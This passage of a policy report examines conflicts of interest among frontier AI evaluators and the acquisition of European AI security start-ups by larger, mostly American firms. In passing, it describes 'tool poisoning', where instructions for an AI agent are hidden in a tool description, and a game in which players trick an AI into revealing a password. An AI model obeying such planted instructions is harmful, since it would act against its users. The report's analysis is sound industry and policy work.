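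Evaluators can also be lenient through adjustments that outsiders don't see. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), studied 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are bundles of debt sold in slices. They found that a leading rating agency often gave AAA, the top grade, to a larger share of the debt than its main model supported. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's standard for the next grade down. An AI evaluator makes similar adjustments when it decides which of a model's successes to count.

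Evidence from accountancy is more reassuring. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined financially distressed American companies and found no significant link between how much auditors earned from consulting and their willingness to warn that a client might not survive. Consulting income therefore did not appear to make auditors lenient. A plausible explanation is that they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputation more than the loss of a client.

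The strongest evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone et al., 2013). The researchers worked with the environmental regulator and 473 industrial plants that had to get outside audits. About half the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

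Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed to the improvement.

Frontier evaluation resembles Gujarat's old pollution-audit system more than American accountancy. Evaluators have little to fear from courts or inspectors, and their customers choose them. Their work is also harder to check than a pollution auditor's. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again the next day, but two competent teams can disagree about whether a model was scheming. On the other hand, many evaluators chose this career because they worry about dangerous AI. That probably makes them more honest than the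 average pollution auditor, but it is a fragile safeguard for an industry that hopes to grow quickly.

### Remedies

A remedy works only if it deals with the source of the influence:

| Tie to the developer | What the evaluator may fear or want | Most suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Losing the next contract | A regulator assigns evaluators and pays them from a pool |
| Control of access | Seeing less of the next model | A legal right of access, or a public record of refusals |
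| Shares | A rise in the developer's value, or a sale to it | Recusal, sale of the shares, a public register |
| Grants | Renewal, or the donor's approval | Pooled money, with donors excluded from selection |

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and needs no new law. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard template for reporting the context of an evaluation, on the grounds that such details shape results as much as technical methods do. The AI Evaluator Forum, which several American and British organisations founded in December 2025, has published a standard, AEF-1, that requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Transluce will use it and will publish which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused. Disclosure helps readers judge a report but does not make the evaluator less dependent.

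Accreditation raises the chance that someone will catch a lenient evaluator. AVERI's group proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. This body could inspect past evaluations and withdraw accreditation. If it repeated one evaluation in five, a firm that softened a single report would face up to a 20% chance of being caught, four times the break-even point in the earlier example. The repeat evaluations would raise the cost of testing by about a fifth.

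Legal liability would discourage leniency, but it suits certifiers better than frontier evaluators. AISI thinks the science is too immature for evaluations to certify that a system is safe, so a court could hardly punish an evaluator for failing to provide that assurance. It could hold an evaluator responsible for claiming to have run tests it skipped. Small firms could not pay the damages from a catastrophe, and the threat of a ruinous lawsuit might drive careful evaluators out of the market. AVERI's group therefore wants limited legal protection for evaluators who follow good practice.

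Pooled funding makes evaluators less dependent on the developers whose models they evaluate. A 0.1% levy on the turnover of a developer with €20 billion in annual sales would raise €20 million a year, more than six times the annual value of the AI Office's tender. Alternatively, insurers could pay for evaluations, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they cover losses only up to a limit, and some want to exclude AI risks from their policies, which would remove their reason to pay.

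*Frontier AI Auditing* does not recommend any one of these payment models, because there is too little evidence about how well they work. But it calls for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. Developers still mostly choose their evaluators and set the terms.

European law already assigns evaluators in a few cases. When the Commission has to assess a high-risk system before it goes on sale, the Commission chooses the notified body and the developer pays. Extending this to the outside evaluations in the Code of Practice would stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator, even if they still paid for the evaluation. The AI Office would need a list of qualified firms for each risk. If a list had only two or three firms, each would know that most developers would eventually come back to it, whatever it wrote.

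A developer could still restrict what an assigned evaluator sees. AVERI's group borrows a rule from accountancy to address this. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion about whatever it could not examine. If Apollo had agreed such a rule with OpenAI, a refusal to show it most of a training run would count against OpenAI's claim that training did not reward subversion. Under the current terms, Apollo can only report that it could not check the claim.

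## Who ends up owning European AI safety companies

A company that monitors AI tools for a bank can see much of what the bank's employees type into them. Some European customers would rather not let an American supplier see this, and a few start-ups appeal to that preference in their sales pitches. But the start-ups' investors will eventually want to sell, and many of the likely buyers are American.

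### European ownership as a selling point

NeuralTrust, a Barcelona company, sells three connected products for controlling AI agents. TrustGate is a gateway that handles every request an agent makes to a model or a tool. TrustGuard looks for attacks and stops them as they happen, and TrustLens finds a company's agents and tracks what they do. In June 2026, NeuralTrust announced a $20 million seed round led by the Munich fund Alstin Capital (NeuralTrust, 2026). The European Innovation Council, which funds start-ups for the EU, and Spain's State Research Agency have also backed it with public money.

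80% of NeuralTrust's customers are in Europe, including the airlines Iberia and Air Europa and the banks Abanca and Banc Sabadell. Banc Sabadell is also an investor, so its decision to buy the software is weaker evidence of demand. NeuralTrust did not mention its nationality as an advantage when it announced its funding round, but Dina (2026), in *NeuralTrust raises $20M to secure enterprise AI agents*, describes the company as offering European banks and governments a non-American security product.

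Velatir, from Odense in Denmark, sells software that shows which AI tools a company's employees and agents use, what data goes into them and what they cost, and lets the company apply one set of rules to all of them. Tech.eu's *Velatir secures €5M seed funding to expand its AI infrastructure across Europe* reports that the platform runs entirely on infrastructure that Europeans own and host, without the big American cloud companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Velatir raises €5m to sell European companies control over their own AI*, quotes co-founder Christian Møller complaining that "sovereign cloud" often means "American platforms with a European label".

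The Nordic fund Spintop Ventures and the Danish fund Ugly Duckling Ventures led Velatir's €5 million round in August 2026. EIFO, Denmark's state export and investment fund, contributed a matching loan. A lender normally has no vote on the sale of a company, so the loan probably does little to keep Velatir Danish.

Sovereignty can mean that Europeans own the supplier, that its servers are in Europe, or that only European governments can order it to hand over data. A supplier may meet one of these definitions but not another. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a warrant can demand data from a provider under American jurisdiction even if its servers are abroad. For example, if a Danish hospital's monitoring records are stored in a Frankfurt data centre run by an American company, US authorities might be able to obtain them with a warrant. If European companies outside American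 jurisdiction run both the data centre and the monitoring service, US investigators would normally have to ask a European government for help.

An American takeover of Velatir could therefore bring its customers' records within reach of a US warrant even if its servers stayed where they are, so its promise about hosting depends on who owns the company. The pitch that Dina attributes to NeuralTrust depends even more on ownership, because it relies on the company not being American.

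Both products monitor whatever AI a company uses, and in Europe much of that comes from the United States, so neither makes its customers less dependent on American models. If an employee pastes a contract into ChatGPT, Velatir can apply the company's rules, but any text the rules allow through still goes to OpenAI. The customer keeps only the monitoring records in European hands. These records are still worth protecting because they show what thousands of employees are working on and where the company's data goes.

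It is hard to tell whether customers pay extra for any of this. Velatir has not disclosed its revenue or customer numbers. NeuralTrust's customers may be mostly European simply because its offices are in Barcelona and London.

Customers who want their supplier to stay European-owned can protect themselves by demanding the right to cancel if it is sold. Suppose a supplier earns €10 million a year from subscriptions, and customers who provide 40% of that would cancel if an American company bought it. A buyer willing to pay eight times annual revenue would then offer €48 million instead of €80 million. If few customers would cancel, the offer would barely change, and the supplier would stay European-owned only until its shareholders received an offer they wanted to accept.

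### Six companies that sold

Between June 2025 and January 2026, six firms with a base in Europe announced that they were selling to larger companies:

| Company | European base | Buyer | Announced | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant Labs | Zurich | Snyk (Boston) | 24 June 2025 | Undisclosed |
| CalypsoAI | Dublin | F5 (Seattle) | 11 September 2025 | $180 million |
| Lakera | Zurich | Check Point (Tel Aviv) | 16 September 2025 | About $190 million |
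| SPLX | Split | Zscaler (San Jose) | 3 November 2025 | $40.6 million, plus shares for staff |
| Chatterbox Labs | London | Red Hat (Raleigh) | 16 December 2025 | Undisclosed |
| Faculty | London | Accenture (Dublin) | 6 January 2026 | Undisclosed |

Four of the buyers are American and Check Point is Israeli. Accenture is legally Irish but trades on the New York Stock Exchange, and City AM's *Accenture bets on British AI talent with Faculty buy* calls it a "Dublin-based US firm".

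Snyk, which checks software for security flaws, bought Invariant Labs the year after Invariant spun out of ETH Zurich (SiliconANGLE, *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities*, 2025). Invariant's researchers had coined the name "tool poisoning" for an attack in which someone hides instructions for an AI agent in the description of a tool the agent uses. Its software, Guardrails, lets developers set security rules for agents. Snyk wanted to protect agents too, and moved the team into its new research arm (Snyk, 2025). In its announcement, Snyk directed readers to Invariant's research and tools but did not commit to maintaining them. Snyk began in London (Quinn, *Snyk To Strengthen AI Defence Offering with Invariant Labs Deal*) and now has its headquarters in Boston.

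CalypsoAI, which F5 bought, is the least European of the six. F5 says only that CalypsoAI had major operations in Dublin, and Paladin Capital Group, a Washington investor, says it led the company's Series A and later rounds (*Paladin led the Series A and follow-on financings for CalypsoAI*). F5 helps companies run and secure their applications, and it wanted to offer them guardrails and red teaming for AI too. When it completed the purchase, it launched F5 AI Guardrails.

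Check Point, a company in Tel Aviv, acquired Lakera, which had headquarters in Zurich and San Francisco. Lakera is best known for Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick an AI into revealing a password. The game has helped Lakera collect more than 80 million attack patterns, which it uses to improve its monitoring software. Check Point wanted that software and Lakera's red teaming for its AI security products, and it planned to build a global research centre around the company (Check Point, 2025). CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* reported that the centre would be in Zurich. The sale could therefore bring research jobs to the city, although Check Point now decides what the researchers work on.

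CTech's $300 million figure was an estimate. Check Point (2026) later reported paying about $190 million in net cash, which normally means the cash paid minus the cash the acquired company held. That figure may leave out other payments, such as shares for staff, but the gap is still large enough to justify caution about press estimates of undisclosed prices.

Lider's *Three Croatian IT Companies Sold in Just One Week* (2025) describes SPLX as a start-up from Split, Croatia, that Kristian Kamber and Ante Gojsalić founded in 2023. It was legally an American company, however. Its software tested AI systems with more than 5,000 simulated attacks. Zscaler (2025) wanted to add this testing, along with SPLX's tools for finding the AI systems a customer has, to the security service it sells to large companies.

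In its quarterly accounts, Zscaler valued SPLX's technology at $13.0 million and its customer relationships at only $1.1 million. It recorded another $32.2 million as goodwill, the part of a price that accountants cannot assign to a specific asset, and attributed this mainly to SPLX's staff and the expected benefits of combining the businesses. (Together, these amounts exceed the $40.6 million price because they don't subtract SPLX's liabilities.) Some employees will also receive Zscaler shares, worth $16.6 million when granted, if they stay. Zscaler evidently valued SPLX's staff and technology much more than its existing sales.

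Chatterbox Labs, founded in 2011, was the oldest of the firms that sold mainly AI testing or monitoring. Red Hat, an open-source software company owned by IBM, says Chatterbox's product measures the risks of AI models and checks that they comply with regulations around the world. Red Hat wanted Chatterbox's safety tests and guardrails for its own AI platform.

Faculty had more than 400 staff and mostly built AI systems for clients, with AI safety as one of several services. Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) reports that it worked closely with the British government, and City AM lists OpenAI and Anthropic among its clients. Accenture (2026) completed its purchase of Faculty in March and made Faculty's co-founder, Marc Warner, Accenture's chief technology officer. Accenture did not disclose the terms, but BusinessCloud reports a price of more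 than $1 billion.

Smaller deals have followed. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the security company Sophos bought Arco Cyber, a British cybersecurity assurance firm, in February 2026, but Arco Cyber's work isn't specific to AI.

### Why they sell early

A founder may reasonably accept an offer that looks low from the outside. Suppose a founder owns 30% of a start-up and a buyer offers €40 million for the company, which would give the founder €12 million. The alternative is to raise two more rounds, each of which shrinks the founder's stake by a fifth, to 19.2%. If the company later sold for €300 million, the founder would get €57.6 million. If it would otherwise be worth nothing, holding out pays on average only when the chance of success is above:

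$$\frac{12}{57.6}\approx 21\%$$

Most people would prefer a certain €12 million to a one-in-five chance of €57.6 million, and many start-ups have worse odds than that. A large venture fund can take such gambles because it owns shares in dozens of companies, but it also needs enough money to pay for the next funding round.

European funds often lack the capital for large funding rounds. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, reported to the Commission in 2024 that the EU accounted for 5% of the venture capital raised by funds worldwide, compared with 52% for the United States. Close to 30% of European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion moved their headquarters abroad between 2008 and 2021, mostly to the United States. These figures cover all industries and predate the recent interest in AI security. White Circle and Geordie AI have since raised large rounds,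 but some of the money came from American funds, so part of the ownership moved abroad without a sale of either company.

Customers' purchasing checks give start-ups another reason to sell themselves to larger companies. A bank has to check the security, finances and contract terms of every new supplier, which can cost more than a year's subscription to a small product. It can avoid much of that work by buying a similar product from a security company it already uses. In mid-2025 Zscaler had over 9,400 customers, including about 40% of the Forbes Global 2000 list of the world's largest public companies. Even Zscaler told investors that customers were taking longer to approve purchases, particularly big ones. A start-up without an existing relationship would probably wait longer still. When SPLX explained its acquisition by Zscaler to customers, it emphasised Zscaler's "reach, infrastructure,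 and scale" (SPLX, 2025).

Several of the companies also had a presence in the United States before they were sold. Lakera had a headquarters in San Francisco, Chatterbox Labs had an office in New York, and SPLX was legally an American company. Apollo Research, which remains independent, opened a San Francisco office in 2026. A European firm that follows its customers to the United States becomes easier for an American company to buy, because the buyer can already see its work and meet its staff.

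A lack of European capital can't fully explain early sales, because start-ups elsewhere sell early too. Larger security firms bought Aim, Prompt Security and Apex, three AI security companies with Israeli roots, according to CTech. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI was buying Promptfoo, an American maker of AI testing software. SecurityWeek also counted 13 cybersecurity deals involving AI companies in 2025, up from eight in 2024. Large security firms appear to be buying AI security companies regardless of where they are based. More European venture capital would probably delay some sales but not prevent most of them.

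### Do the sales weaken Europe?

Critics of these sales argue that Europe needs its own experts to check foreign models. A testing firm with an American parent might hesitate to help the AI Office restrict an American model, just as an American contractor might. The parent could also reassign the firm's researchers to projects for business customers.

The sales so far offer limited support for this argument. Most of the six companies mainly protected businesses that use AI, and their products did not give regulators access to unreleased models. The AI Office has also chosen American specialists for some of its most sensitive work, so it doesn't insist on European ownership. None of the acquired firms is publicly known to have refused to help a European authority.

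Faculty is the critics' strongest example because it had worked with both the British government and frontier developers. The government can still hire the same people, but it is now one client of Accenture, which has about 784,000 employees. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which could make it less eager to publicise a model's dangers.

A sale of Apollo would matter much more, because Europe has few other firms that can test frontier models for scheming. Apollo is a public benefit corporation, but its directors could still agree to a sale if they decided that a larger owner would serve both its purpose and its shareholders.

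Defenders of the sales say that they repay investors, who can then back other companies. SPLX sold for about four and a half times the $9 million that Lider reports it had raised, and SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025) gives a ratio of more than four for CalypsoAI. These ratios overstate investors' gains, because founders and employees own part of a start-up. If SPLX's investors owned 40% of it, their $9 million became about $16 million, or 1.8 times as much:

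$$\frac{0.4\times 40.6}{9}\approx 1.8$$

That would still be a good return, since they had invested most of the money only seven months earlier. DNV's *SPLX joins forces with Zscaler to secure the future of AI* calls the sale a "successful exit" for the venture arm of DNV, a Norwegian certification company. But some of the proceeds from these sales went to American investors. CalypsoAI had American backers, and Citi Ventures' *Congratulating Lakera on its recent acquisition* (2025) says that the American bank's venture arm invested in Lakera in 2024.

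The argument that acquisitions spread safety tools is also plausible. Check Point says its products protect more than 100,000 organisations, far more than a young company could reach alone. The benefit depends on how many of those organisations use the AI products, and the buyers' announcements do not include that figure.

The future of free public tools is less certain after a sale. If a new owner stops maintaining open-source software, other people can continue from the published code, but only if they have the time and skill. OpenAI promised to keep improving Promptfoo's open-source software, while Snyk's announcement promised Invariant's users less. Outsiders would find Check Point's Gandalf harder to replace, because much of its value lies in the attacks that players have contributed over the years.

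The evidence is mixed on whether selling a company frees its founders to start another. Warner now works for Accenture, and SPLX's employees would lose some of their shares if they left Zscaler soon. But Martin Vechev, a professor at ETH Zurich, co-founded DeepCode, which Snyk bought in 2020, and then helped to found LatticeFlow AI, the company behind COMPL-AI. He was also one of Invariant Labs' leaders when Snyk bought it. Employees can start companies too, and some of Geordie AI's founders had worked at Snyk. Faculty's fellowships help researchers move from universities into industry, and eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* reports that Accenture plans to extend them to other countries.

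For many customers, the buyer's business probably matters more than its nationality. After the sale, a company that used Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's would be relying on a tool owned by one of the two. Check Point, Zscaler and F5 do not compete with frontier developers, so they have less reason to favour one of them. A European government worried about American warrants, however, would be safer with a European owner, even one that also built models.

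Buying these companies to keep them European would be expensive for governments. The three with published prices sold for about $411 million in total, roughly 39 times the budget of the AI Office's tender (at $1.15 to the euro). Britain's National Security and Investment Act lets ministers block takeovers or attach conditions to them if they find a risk to national security, and its list of sensitive technologies includes some kinds of AI. That power does little to stop a company from gradually moving to San Francisco as it opens an office there, hires more people and finds most of its customers nearby.

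Public bodies can protect their own projects more cheaply through contracts. They can reserve the right to end a contract after a takeover and require a new owner to keep the agreed experts on the project until it finishes. The AI Office already keeps the private tests that its contractors write, so it would still have them if a contractor were sold.
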